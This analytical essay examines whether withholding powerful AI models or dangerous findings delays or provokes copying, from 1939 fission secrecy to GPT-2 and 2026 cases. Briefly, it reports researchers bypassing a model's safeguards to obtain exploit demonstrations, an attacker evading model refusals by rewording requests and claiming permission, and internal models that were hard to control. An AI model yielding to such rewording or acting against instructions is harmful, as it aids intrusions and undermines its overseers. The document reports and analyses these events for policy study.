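On Friday 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. The Commerce Department issued the order under export-control law, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone.

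Reports differ on the government's reasons. Anthropic says the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit one. Siddiqui (2026), in *Anthropic's most advanced AI models could be restored shortly*, cites reports that officials were worried about SK Telecom, a South Korean company in Glasswing, because of its alleged ties to China. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter had given no details and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

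Anthropic responded to the Amazon report as AISLE and Vidoc had responded to its own announcement, by pointing to what other models could do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. In April Anthropic had emphasized what its model could do that others couldn't, but by June it had strong reason to emphasize the abilities they shared. The two positions are compatible, since Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block the rarer skills. Anthropic added a classifier that stopped the Amazon technique over 99% of the time but also refused harmless requests more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

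| Date (2026) | Who could use the models |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin using an early Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | Eleven launch partners and over 40 other organisations get Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends Glasswing to about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, and a few Glasswing partners get Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic switches off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers |
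| 26 June to 1 July | Some US organisations regain Mythos 5, then the public regains Fable 5 |
| 6 October | Security professionals can apply for three levels of access to Anthropic's models, including Mythos 5.1 |

Those eighteen days may have helped open models more than the refusal in April did. Foreign companies had learned that an American order could cut off their access to a tool overnight, and nobody can withdraw weights that a company has already downloaded. AISI lists this dependability among the benefits of open-weight models. But it is a reason to use open models rather than to build them, and the interruption was too recent and too short to explain any model that came out that summer.

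Anthropic's large rivals mostly responded by copying its defensive programme or helping with it, and by competing with its products. OpenAI set up its own programme for defenders, Daybreak, and in June announced Patch the Planet, a project with the security company Trail of Bits to make open-source software safer. Amazon, Microsoft and Google joined Anthropic in drafting a common scale for how serious it is when somebody gets round a model's safeguards. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had planned to take Fable 5 out of its subscriptions and charge for it by use, partly because it was short of computing power. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, thinks competition from GPT-5.6 Sol, and perhaps from Kimi K3, made that plan untenable.

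### Was the delay worth having?

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that governments can't keep such abilities away from criminals and should work on making computer systems more secure. Uren describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies using Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The man gave vague instructions, and the models supplied most of the skill. In over 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged ten requests in total, and he got past each refusal by rewording the request and saying that he had permission. Uren thinks the man could now do the same with an open-weight model on his own computer.

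This is good evidence that ordinary hacking no longer requires a leading model. But Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because it could do more than ordinary hacking, and Uren acknowledges that open models were still worse at finding and exploiting new flaws. Strengthening computer systems, as he advises, also takes time, and restricting a model is one way to gain that time.

AISI argues for delay on those grounds, calling the lag "preparation time" in which defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Some of this increase must reflect spending by Anthropic and OpenAI on the search, and earlier models might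 have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody repairs it and users install the repair. By April, developers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found, and by June Anthropic described verification, disclosure and repair as the bottleneck. A delay of a few months would help a browser maker with automatic updates much more than a hospital with old equipment. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools, but it had given only about 200 organisations access.

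Some supporters of open models valued the delay too. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written in the week of the announcement, calls it "a total blessing" that open models reproduce a closed model's abilities only after 6 to 18 months. The essay's guess is that a model the size of Mythos Preview would need about 100 high-end chips, at around $10,000 a day, so few people could run it even with the weights. It also objects to relying on a single private company to judge the security of everyone's infrastructure.

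The essay responded to a wave of calls to restrict open-weight models, which the announcement had set off. It notes that people had raised similar fears after GPT-2 and GPT-4. Anthropic's refusal therefore provoked both people who wanted more openness and people who wanted less, and the second group seems to have reacted at least as quickly. Counting only the attempts to undo a restriction would leave out the calls for more restrictions.

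On this evidence, the debate was moot for finding flaws in code, because older models could already do much of that, but not for exploits. Defenders had at least three months, and perhaps much longer, in which no open-weight model could match Mythos Preview. It is much harder to say how many attacks that prevented, since nobody can observe what criminals would have done with the model.

### Models that outsiders hardly see

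By November, the debate had shifted from who should get a new model to whether anyone outside the companies should. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, which had been hard to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Staff also debated keeping future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

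The reason differs from the one Anthropic gave in April. A company worried about misuse can look for trustworthy users, as Anthropic did with Glasswing, but a careful partner may not help much if the worry is that the model itself will act against instructions. Anthropic had already judged in April that the risk from Mythos Preview acting on its own was very low, but higher than for any earlier model.

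The models in the Axios report also give outsiders much less to react to. Mythos Preview had a name, published scores and a list of flaws that AISLE could test other models on within two days. The models Axios described have none of these, so competitors have learned little except that better models exist, which they presumably already assumed. Mythos Preview was in a similar position for the six weeks between Anthropic's staff starting to use it and the announcement. Hardly anyone outside the company and its early partners could have objected to the restriction then, or tried to copy the model because of it.

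## What happened when physicists, biologists and cryptographers held results back?

Physicists, biologists and cryptographers held back dangerous results long before AI companies did. Some announced that they were withholding results, and others kept that secret too. Most of these cases ended years ago, so we know what other researchers did in the meantime and how the results became public. But these are the famous cases, and they would not include a result that somebody suppressed completely.

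| Case | Did outsiders know? | Did others try to reproduce it? | How long did it last? | What ended it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons from fission, 1939 | No, physicists wrote to each other privately | A team in Paris was already doing the same experiment | A few weeks | The Paris team kept publishing |
| American fission research, from 1940 | Not officially, but papers stopped appearing | Germany and the Soviet Union had their own programmes | About five years | The atomic bombs of August 1945 |
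| Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | Yes | No known attempt | Four to six months | An advisory board changed its recommendation |
| Botulinum toxin sequence, 2013 | Yes | Government scientists sequenced the same strain | Just over a year | Other scientists published the sequence |
| Public-key cryptography paper, 1977 | Yes | No need, since a magazine had described the method | A few months | The university decided it could send the paper out |
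| DNS flaw, 2008 | Yes | Yes, by guessing | 13 days of a planned 29 | A correct guess and an accidental confirmation |
| PHP flaws, 2026 | Not until a leak | Attackers had working attacks within days of the fix | Until 21 October | The leak and an emergency fix |
| Weaknesses in encryption, 2026 | Officially from 2 December | OpenAI reportedly reproduced Anthropic's finding | Since about October | Still in force |

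### Szilard's appeal and Joliot-Curie's refusal

In Berlin in December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them, and they published within weeks. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that if each split released more neutrons, these could split further atoms in a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose laboratory was likely to look for those neutrons. He raised the idea of keeping such results out of the journals because he feared what certain governments would do with them.

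Joliot-Curie did not reply. His team found the neutrons and published in *Nature* on 18 March. Two groups at Columbia University, one including Szilard and the other Enrico Fermi, found them at about the same time. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* but asked the editor to delay publication. At the end of March Victor Weisskopf, another émigré physicist, cabled Paris with a fuller proposal. Physicists would still submit papers to establish who had been first, but journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in friendly countries would share the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists were willing to cooperate. Joliot-Curie's team answered that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, since an American news service had reported related work in February.

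The Columbia papers came out in April. On 22 April the Paris team published an estimate that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons. The true figure is nearer 2.5, but either number made a chain reaction look feasible. Two days later Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, in Hamburg, wrote to the German War Office about nuclear explosives, and by the end of the month the German government had held its first meeting on uranium.

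Joliot-Curie's refusal alone defeated a plan that most of the others accepted, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. But Szilard's request didn't cause the French work or speed it up, because the team in Paris was already pursuing the question, so withholding failed here without provoking anyone. The German response also shows that open publication can speed up rivals, which has to be weighed against any claim that secrecy does.

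### When the papers stopped

After war broke out in September 1939, American physicists became more willing to withhold results. In 1940 Szilard pressed a reluctant Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite, a cheap material, would work in a reactor. German physicists made their own measurement, got a mistakenly discouraging result and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much that error mattered, but Fermi's figure would probably have helped to correct it.

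Other physicists were still publishing. In June 1940 two in California reported the discovery of element 93 in the *Physical Review*, and British scientists protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then helped to set up a committee under the National Research Council. Editors sent it papers on fission, and it advised them which to hold. The scheme was voluntary, but authors kept their claim to have been first, because journals recorded the date they received each paper and printed it after the war. The discoverers of plutonium submitted papers in early 1941 that appeared in 1946.

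When physicists stopped publishing on fission, their silence suggested that they were working on it in secret. They had published about a hundred papers on the subject in 1939, so a reader who knew the field could easily notice the change. In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, and they had published a short note in the *Physical Review*. Early in 1942 Flerov, by then a lieutenant in the Soviet air force, looked through foreign journals in a university library at Voronezh for responses to the note. He found none, and almost nothing else on fission. The best-known American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on it altogether. Flerov concluded that they must be working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

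This is an attention hazard that arose without any announcement. Flerov learned from the gap that a rival power took the subject seriously, but he did not learn how to build anything. The effect on Soviet policy is much less certain, and Stalin may never have read Flerov's letter. In the autumn of 1941, Soviet spies had already obtained a secret British report on the feasibility of a bomb, according to David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). The Soviet government ordered uranium research to resume in September 1942, and it would very likely have done so without Flerov.

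Flerov could draw his inference only because the physicists had published so much on fission before. Many AI companies also publish regularly, and their competitors, who follow this work closely, could notice if it stopped. But a competitor in 2026 hardly needs such a clue to know that large language models are worth building.

### Bird flu and a toxin

When biologists have held back results, they have usually done so openly. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, submitted papers on how H5N1 bird flu might become able to spread between mammals. The virus rarely infects people but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. In December the US government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended, for the first time, that journals leave out the details that would let others repeat the work, and asked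 *Science* and *Nature* to print only the conclusions.

The board could not compel anyone, but the journals agreed to wait while officials looked for a way to give the details to scientists and health authorities who needed them. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop experiments of this kind for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

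Selective access was very hard to arrange because any scheme had to satisfy both export law and freedom-of-information law, and officials never got one working. In February a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised versions and supported publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

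We know of no laboratory that raced to repeat the experiments in those months, although the dispute had made two specialist papers world news. The work required a high-security laboratory, and many of the people who ran one had signed the pause or depended on public money. They also expected the full papers fairly soon. Many flu researchers cared about openness and objected strongly to the board's request, but they argued with the board instead of repeating the work, and they largely got their way.

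Even so, the dispute led to more oversight. In March 2012 the US government introduced a policy for reviewing dual-use research, meaning research that can be used for both good and harm. From 2014 to 2017 it also stopped funding some of these experiments. Withholding results may therefore prompt people to seek more restriction, as some did after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview.

In October 2013 scientists at the California Department of Public Health reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, the first in about forty years. Biologists normally put new gene sequences in a public database, but the Californians withheld this one because they feared that no existing antitoxin would work against the toxin. By the end of 2014 scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration had sequenced the strain themselves and published the result. In 2015 the Centers for Disease Control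 and Prevention reported that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin, which was a hybrid of known types.

The other laboratories had to find out what the toxin was, so they had reason to do this work even without a grievance. Their findings showed that the Californians had overestimated the danger. But they needed a sample of the bacterium, so the people who held the samples controlled the pace of the work. A developer that withholds a model's weights can similarly decide who checks its warnings.

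### The agency and the academics

Until the 1970s governments did most of the serious research on cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret. Then academics at Stanford and MIT began to publish on public-key methods, which let two people communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an employee of the US National Security Agency (NSA), wrote to warn a professional society of engineers that presenting such work at an international conference might break the law on exporting weapons. The NSA, which intercepts and decodes foreign communications, said that he had written on his own initiative.

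The warning delayed some papers and drew attention to all of them. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT had found a practical public-key method, now called RSA. *Scientific American* had described it in August and offered readers the technical paper, and thousands wrote in. MIT held up the mailing while its lawyers considered the risk, then sent the copies out in December. At the conference in October, Martin Hellman of Stanford gave his students' talks himself, because the university's lawyers thought a professor would be easier to defend. Steven Levy recounts the dispute in *Crypto* (2001). The warning plainly annoyed the academics, but they were publishing their own discoveries, so nobody had to reproduce anything.

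The NSA then tried persuasion. In 1981, a study group of academics and officials proposed that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but researchers could refuse. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. Many researchers did send papers, and the agency seems to have asked for few changes. In 1989, the agency asked Xerox not to publish a paper on encryption by Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose talks Hellman had given. But a reviewer's copy reached John Gilmore, a programmer who disliked the agency's influence, and he posted it on the internet. Gilmore was certainly reacting to the restriction, but he had a leaked copy and did not need to replicate the research.

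The academics' discoveries can be compared with an earlier one that was kept secret. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out essentially the same method as RSA in 1973, and GCHQ kept it secret until 1997. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman rediscovered it about four years after Cocks. The secrecy did not prevent the rediscovery, and it could not have provoked it, because they did not know that anything was being withheld. This is only one case, though, and GCHQ presumably has other secrets that nobody has yet rediscovered.

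### Guessing a flaw in thirteen days

In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. He followed the usual practice of telling the software makers first, and they released fixes together on 8 July. Kaminsky planned to explain the flaw at a conference on 6 August and asked other researchers not to speculate publicly until then.

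Some researchers doubted that Kaminsky had found anything new. He had asked people not to speculate about the flaw, but on 21 July Thomas Dullien, a researcher known as Halvar Flake who did not specialise in DNS, posted a guess on his blog. Dullien argued that attackers could work out the answer too, so the silence mostly kept everyone else ignorant. His guess was close enough that a security company whose staff knew the details accidentally published a post confirming them. The company soon withdrew the post, but others had copied it, and working attack code was public within two days.

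Dullien's post is one of the clearest counter-reactions in any of these fields, because it was about Kaminsky's request and Dullien would have had no reason to write it otherwise. The embargo still did some good. Kaminsky ran a website where people could check whether their servers were vulnerable, and he reported that the vulnerable share of those tested fell from about 86% in the first days to about 52% by 24 July.

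The PHP flaws of October 2026 came out even sooner. During audits with OpenAI and Google models, security researchers found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The project released fixes on 21 October. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), word had leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Many people feared that attackers with AI would work faster than the fixes could spread. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of large-scale attacks.

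Nobody has shown that the person who leaked word of the PHP flaws objected to the secrecy. An embargo like this has to include the people who write and distribute the fix, and any one of them can end it through carelessness.

### What carries over to AI models

The cases differ most in what a copier needs. Dullien needed a hint and some thought, a flu laboratory needed rare facilities, and a wartime bomb programme needed a large part of a country's industry. Copying a leading AI model is much closer to the bomb programme. The quick collapse of the DNS embargo is therefore poor evidence about how soon someone will copy a model, but better evidence about methods such as o1's, which a well-equipped rival could use as soon as it worked them out.

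Another difference is that embargoes on software flaws are supposed to end. Kaminsky gave a date for publishing his details, and the Californian scientists were similarly waiting for an antitoxin before publishing theirs. People tolerate a restriction more easily when they know what will end it. OpenAI offered something similar with GPT-2 once it adopted staged release. But no single fix exists for a language model that can write propaganda or find software flaws, so its developer usually can't say what would end the restriction.

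Breit's committee and the flu board could also work through a few journals, and the flu researchers through a few funders. AI companies, however, can publish on their own websites and pay for their own research. The nearest equivalent to these journals and funders is probably the supply of computing power, but cloud companies and chip makers have often helped people copy models. Breit's method of protecting credit would be easier to adopt. A researcher who had copied a withheld model could register the work privately and get public recognition later. This might satisfy someone who wanted to be first, but it would not help someone who wanted to use the model.

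Selective access works better for AI than it did for the flu papers, because a developer can let people use a model for years without giving them the weights. Anyone allowed to read the withheld part of a paper has all the information in it.

### Unpublished weaknesses in encryption

In December 2026 the NSA was again in a dispute about cryptography outside the government, but by then AI models were doing much of the research, and some of their results were public. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers had used Mythos Preview to improve attacks on a new digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither finding affected systems in use, but anyone following the subject already knew that AI could make such discoveries.

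On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption that should withstand quantum computers. It said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in current use. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. The companies consulted officials about what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings, and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

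In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that by then the companies and the government had been talking privately since the summer. The companies thought they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, but had not done so. In *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, Tangermann (2026) relays a *New York Times* report about a weakness in elliptic curve cryptography, which protects web browsing, messages and cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic had reportedly known about it since at least October, and OpenAI had replicated the finding in November.

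If those dates are right, OpenAI, a close rival, matched Anthropic's result in about a month, before there was any public refusal to react to. "Replicated" could mean that OpenAI knew of Anthropic's result and set out to repeat it, or that it got there second. The companies' own word, "separately", suggests the latter. Either way, this looks more like the Columbia and Paris teams finding the same neutrons in 1939 than a protest against withholding.

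Accounts differ on whether the companies also paused their cryptography research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed sources who say that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google paused it at the NSA's request. Anthropic had reportedly been waiting since October, and Google's work had reportedly nearly stopped in November. The sources also say the agency was considering security clearances for researchers and a right to see important findings first. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had paused. The joint statement does not mention a pause. By 8 December, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026), the NSA was disputing reports that it had asked for one.

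Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, distinguishes between hiding a result and stopping the research. In her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, because engineers need time to respond. But she opposes slowing the research itself. People trust an encryption method because experts have tried for years to break it, and she doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. She discloses in the article that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She was writing the day before the joint statement, in which Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument, evidently because they wanted readers to see their secrecy as the kind she accepts.

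Outsiders began interpreting the official warning the same day. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared its wording with the agency's earlier recommendations and concluded that a common size of elliptic curve was probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. The later *New York Times* report also pointed to elliptic curves. Like Flerov, Valsorda reasoned from what was missing, here the algorithms that the agency no longer seemed to trust. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, cautions that this method can mislead, because the NSA often recommends one algorithm from a family without implying that the others are insecure.

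Some early readings did go too far. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and told people to include RSA among the systems at risk. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) recounts how he then retreated to advising them to follow the NSA's guidelines. The government could hardly have avoided all of this, because it had to tell people which systems to replace, which also tells attackers where to look.

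Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, takes the inference further, suspecting that the NSA had known of the weakness for over a decade and disclosed it only because AI models could now find it. His evidence is a set of old recommendations that seem oddly cautious about elliptic curves. This is speculation, though GCHQ's long silence about Cocks's work shows that an agency can keep such a secret.

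Several people expect Chinese developers to find the same results soon, but none of them names a group that has started looking. Wang guesses it will take between a few months and a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, quotes an estimate of six to nine months for open-weight Chinese models and thinks 12 months is more likely. These guesses are based on the general gap between American and Chinese models, so they are estimates of how long catching up would take at the usual rate, without provocation. A Chinese discovery in the second half of 2027 would not show that the secrecy had sped anyone up.

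The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". Mowshowitz disagrees and thinks governments can largely restrict research of this kind, at least for a while. He estimates that a pause would gain between a few months and a year or two, but the American companies would not know what other people were about to break, and defenders would find it harder to prepare. He also points out that the companies were putting very little effort into breaking encryption compared with improving their models in general. Pausing the encryption research would not stop that general improvement, and each stronger model makes the same weaknesses easier to find for anyone who looks.

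## Would the replications have come anyway?

The guesses about how soon Chinese developers will find the same weaknesses in encryption all start from the usual gap between American and Chinese models. Most arguments about withheld models lack such a baseline. People see that a developer withheld a model and that a copy appeared, and they infer that withholding the model caused the copy. To check this, we need to know when a comparable model would have become public if the developer had acted differently, which depends on whether the alternative was to say nothing or to release the model.

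### Futility, acceleration and perversity

When people say that withholding a model backfires, they may be making any of these claims:

- **Futility:** others publish a comparable model regardless, so withholding achieves little.
- **Acceleration:** others publish a comparable model sooner than if the developer had kept its own model secret.
- **Perversity:** the capability spreads sooner than if the developer had released the model.

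The terms "futility" and "perversity" come from the economist Albert Hirschman, whose book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) examined arguments against political reforms since the French Revolution. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) summarises his definitions: a proposal is futile if it would not noticeably reduce the problem, and perverse if it would make the problem worse. Hirschman's third argument, jeopardy, is that a reform endangers something else of value. Critics who say that withholding models harms science are making a jeopardy argument, and we can't tell from the dates of copies whether they are right.

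Hirschman thought people used these arguments too readily. In an article for The American Prospect, he warned that being able to imagine a perverse reaction is very weak evidence that it is likely. He also noticed that reformers make their own futility argument when they call their policy the tide of history and say resisting it is pointless. Supporters of open AI sometimes argue this way. Campbell, the doctoral student who commented on company discipline, told Shevlane that "you can't really hold technological progress back" and compared AI to the atomic bomb.

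In the long run he is probably right about most models. Nearly 500 organisations had papers at ICML 2020, one of the field's main conferences, and only one of them has to publish a copy. OpenAI accepted this too. Solaiman and colleagues wrote in November 2019 that obscurity could no longer protect GPT-2, because motivated people could replicate it from OpenAI's description and the smaller versions it had released. But withholding can still help a developer that only wanted some months to prepare, even if someone eventually publishes a copy.

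Perversity can't be true of the withheld model itself. If a developer releases a model on the first day it can, the public has it on day 0. If the developer withholds it and somebody publishes an equally good copy on day *t*, the public has waited *t* days. However much the refusal annoys people, *t* can't be negative unless somebody had already published an equivalent, in which case the developer had nothing to withhold. At worst, withholding gains the developer almost no time.

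Withholding one model could still speed up the spread of later ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that withholding a model delays its spread by 189 days, and that the people who copy it keep their team, code and data. When the developer withholds its next model, the same team copies it in 300 days, whereas beginners would have needed 500. Withholding the first model has then brought the second model's spread forward by 200 days. Since the second model is probably more powerful, the developer might well regret withholding the first.

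This would require people to learn more from rebuilding the first model than from having it. They might, because rebuilding a model teaches them how to train one. But released weights also attract people to the field and give them something to improve. The GPT-2 dispute produced a popular dataset and gave Leahy experience that he took to EleutherAI, but EleutherAI was still well short of GPT-3 after 19 months. BLOOM, the first model of GPT-3's size that anyone could download, depended on a French public supercomputer. So a perverse effect on later models remains possible, but the history of GPT-3 gives it little support.

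### The GPT-2 dates

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. Gokaslan and Cohen published OpenGPT-2 189 days later, on 22 August, and OpenAI released the full model 264 days after the announcement, on 5 November. The copy therefore ended the restriction 75 days early, shortening it by about 28%.

This assumes that OpenAI would have released the model in November anyway. OpenAI said on 20 August, two days before OpenGPT-2 appeared, that it planned to release the full model in a few months unless its partners' findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind. A November release fits that plan, though the copies may have made OpenAI more committed to it.

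The 189 days also fall within Shevlane's estimate that the restriction gained four to seven months. The lower figure presumably reflects Grover, because people could get its largest version by email from late May with very little checking. The upper figure fits the release of CTRL in September.

Technical difficulty explains only part of this delay. The Grover team had a model of the same size about 105 days after the announcement, but chose not to post the weights online. So for roughly the last 84 of the 189 days, at least one group outside OpenAI could have published a comparable model.

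To measure acceleration, we would need to know when a comparable model would have become public if OpenAI had kept GPT-2 secret. Nobody knows this, so the dates in the first column below are invented.

| First comparable public model if OpenAI had said nothing | Days after 14 February | Effect of the announced refusal, compared with silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2019 | 137 | Delayed the first public copy by 52 days |
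| 22 August 2019 | 189 | None |
| 1 December 2019 | 290 | Brought the first public copy forward by 101 days |

In every row, the public still waited 189 days longer than if OpenAI had released GPT-2 in February. So an announced refusal can speed up copying compared with silence and still slow the model's spread compared with release. The first row is possible because OpenAI's warning persuaded several groups to hold back, which silence could not have done.

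The third row nevertheless seems more realistic. Gokaslan and colleagues wanted to supply the model that OpenAI had not released, and they used OpenAI's published method, so OpenGPT-2 would not have existed if OpenAI had kept quiet. A comparable model would have had to come from somebody working independently. Google was the obvious candidate, and in October 2019 it published T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters. If T5 counts as comparable, OpenAI's announcement brought an open model forward by 40 to 70 days. But Google designed T5 for tasks such as translating or summarising text, and it was less suited to writing long articles from scratch, so the first real equivalent might have come later. On the other hand, Google might have released something more like GPT-2 if OpenAI had never raised the alarm.

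Even if the announcement sped up copying, the refusal may have contributed little. OpenAI also published a paper and code, and showed that the method worked. Cottier's estimate for GPT-3 measures the effect of the news, not of the refusal. To isolate the effect of the refusal, we would have to compare what happened after February 2019 with what would have happened if OpenAI had announced the same results but promised a release date.

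OpenAI's staff monitored online forums for people interested in misusing GPT-2, and they attributed the discussion they found to press coverage of the announcement. According to Solaiman and colleagues, the discussion had declined by the time of the second release in May, and the people involved showed little technical understanding. The warning evidently attracted some people interested in misuse, but mostly people who could not build a model. The monitoring could not rule out more capable groups, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

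### Why the known copies mislead

Developers are most likely to withhold impressive models, which are also the ones rivals are most likely to copy. Copying would therefore be common among withheld models even if withholding them had no effect on anyone.

Comparing withheld models with released ones doesn't solve this problem. People who can download a model seldom need to rebuild it, so released models will nearly always have fewer replications. Exceptions, such as the attempts to recreate DeepSeek's R1, happen when a developer publishes the weights but not everything used to make them. A better comparison would be with equally impressive models that developers withheld without telling anyone, but outsiders don't know which models those are.

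Many copies also stay private. On 20 August 2019 there was no public copy of the full GPT-2, although OpenAI had by then spoken to more than five groups that had replicated it. Two days later there was one. A count of public copies therefore measures decisions to publish more than decisions to build. Failed attempts are even harder to find. We know about Leahy's only because he announced it before he discovered how poor his model was.

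Some rivals were already at work, as OpenAI was on GPT-5.5 when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. When a similar model appears a year later, it is harder to tell whether the announcement prompted it, because its developers may have started before the announcement, or afterwards for other reasons.

These problems mostly make provocation look more common than it is, but at least one makes it look less common. A developer has little reason to withhold something that others already offer or could easily build. OpenAI released its second version of GPT-2 partly for this reason. The models that stay withheld are therefore likely to be harder to copy than the rest, which could hide an increase in people's willingness to try.

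### Withheld models that caused less fuss

There are some withheld models that people never rallied around. Google's chatbot Meena, announced in January 2020, looks like a good example at first. MIT Technology Review called Google's decision to check the model for safety and bias before letting the public try it "probably a good thing". Google gave reasons similar to OpenAI's, but in a much milder tone.

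Even so, a similar model appeared sooner after Meena than OpenGPT-2 had after GPT-2. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) announced Meena on 28 January in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*. In April, Facebook researchers published the weights and code of a family of chatbots called BlenderBot. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) write in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* that their version with 2.7 billion parameters "roughly mimics the architectural choices" of Meena. When they asked people to compare conversations, 75% found their best model more engaging than Meena, and 65% found it more human.

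Facebook therefore borrowed from Meena and used it as a target, but the work doesn't look like a protest. The team already had its own chatbot software and conversation datasets. It used these to train the model to combine knowledge, empathy and a consistent personality, and it disagreed with Google about how best to choose the words of a reply. Roller and colleagues did say that releasing a model is the most reliable way to let others understand what it can do, but that reason to publish their own model would have applied whatever Google did. A public rival appeared about three months after Google's mild refusal, whereas two students took six months to copy GPT-2 after the loud refusal to release it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Facebook had far more resources than the students, but it shows that a copy can arrive quickly even when hardly anybody is angry.

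| Model | Announced | How the developer withheld it | First comparable model anyone could download | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Prominent warning about misuse | OpenGPT-2 | 189 days |
| Meena | January 2020 | Brief statement about safety and bias | BlenderBot | About 3 months |
| Turing-NLG | February 2020 | Little public discussion | GPT-NeoX-20B, by size | 2 years |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Sold access | BLOOM, by size | About 25 months |
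| Gopher | December 2021 | A year of silence, then a paper | No known copy | Unknown |

Microsoft's Turing-NLG is a cleaner case. It had 17 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as GPT-3, so it should have been far easier to copy. Yet an open model of its size took almost as long to appear as one of GPT-3's size, and EleutherAI built it while trying to match GPT-3. OpenAI overtook Turing-NLG within four months, and anyone willing to spend a year on a replication would naturally choose the better and more famous model. Fame seems to influence which models people copy, but GPT-3 owed much of its fame to what users made with it, so this doesn't show that people copied it because OpenAI withheld it.

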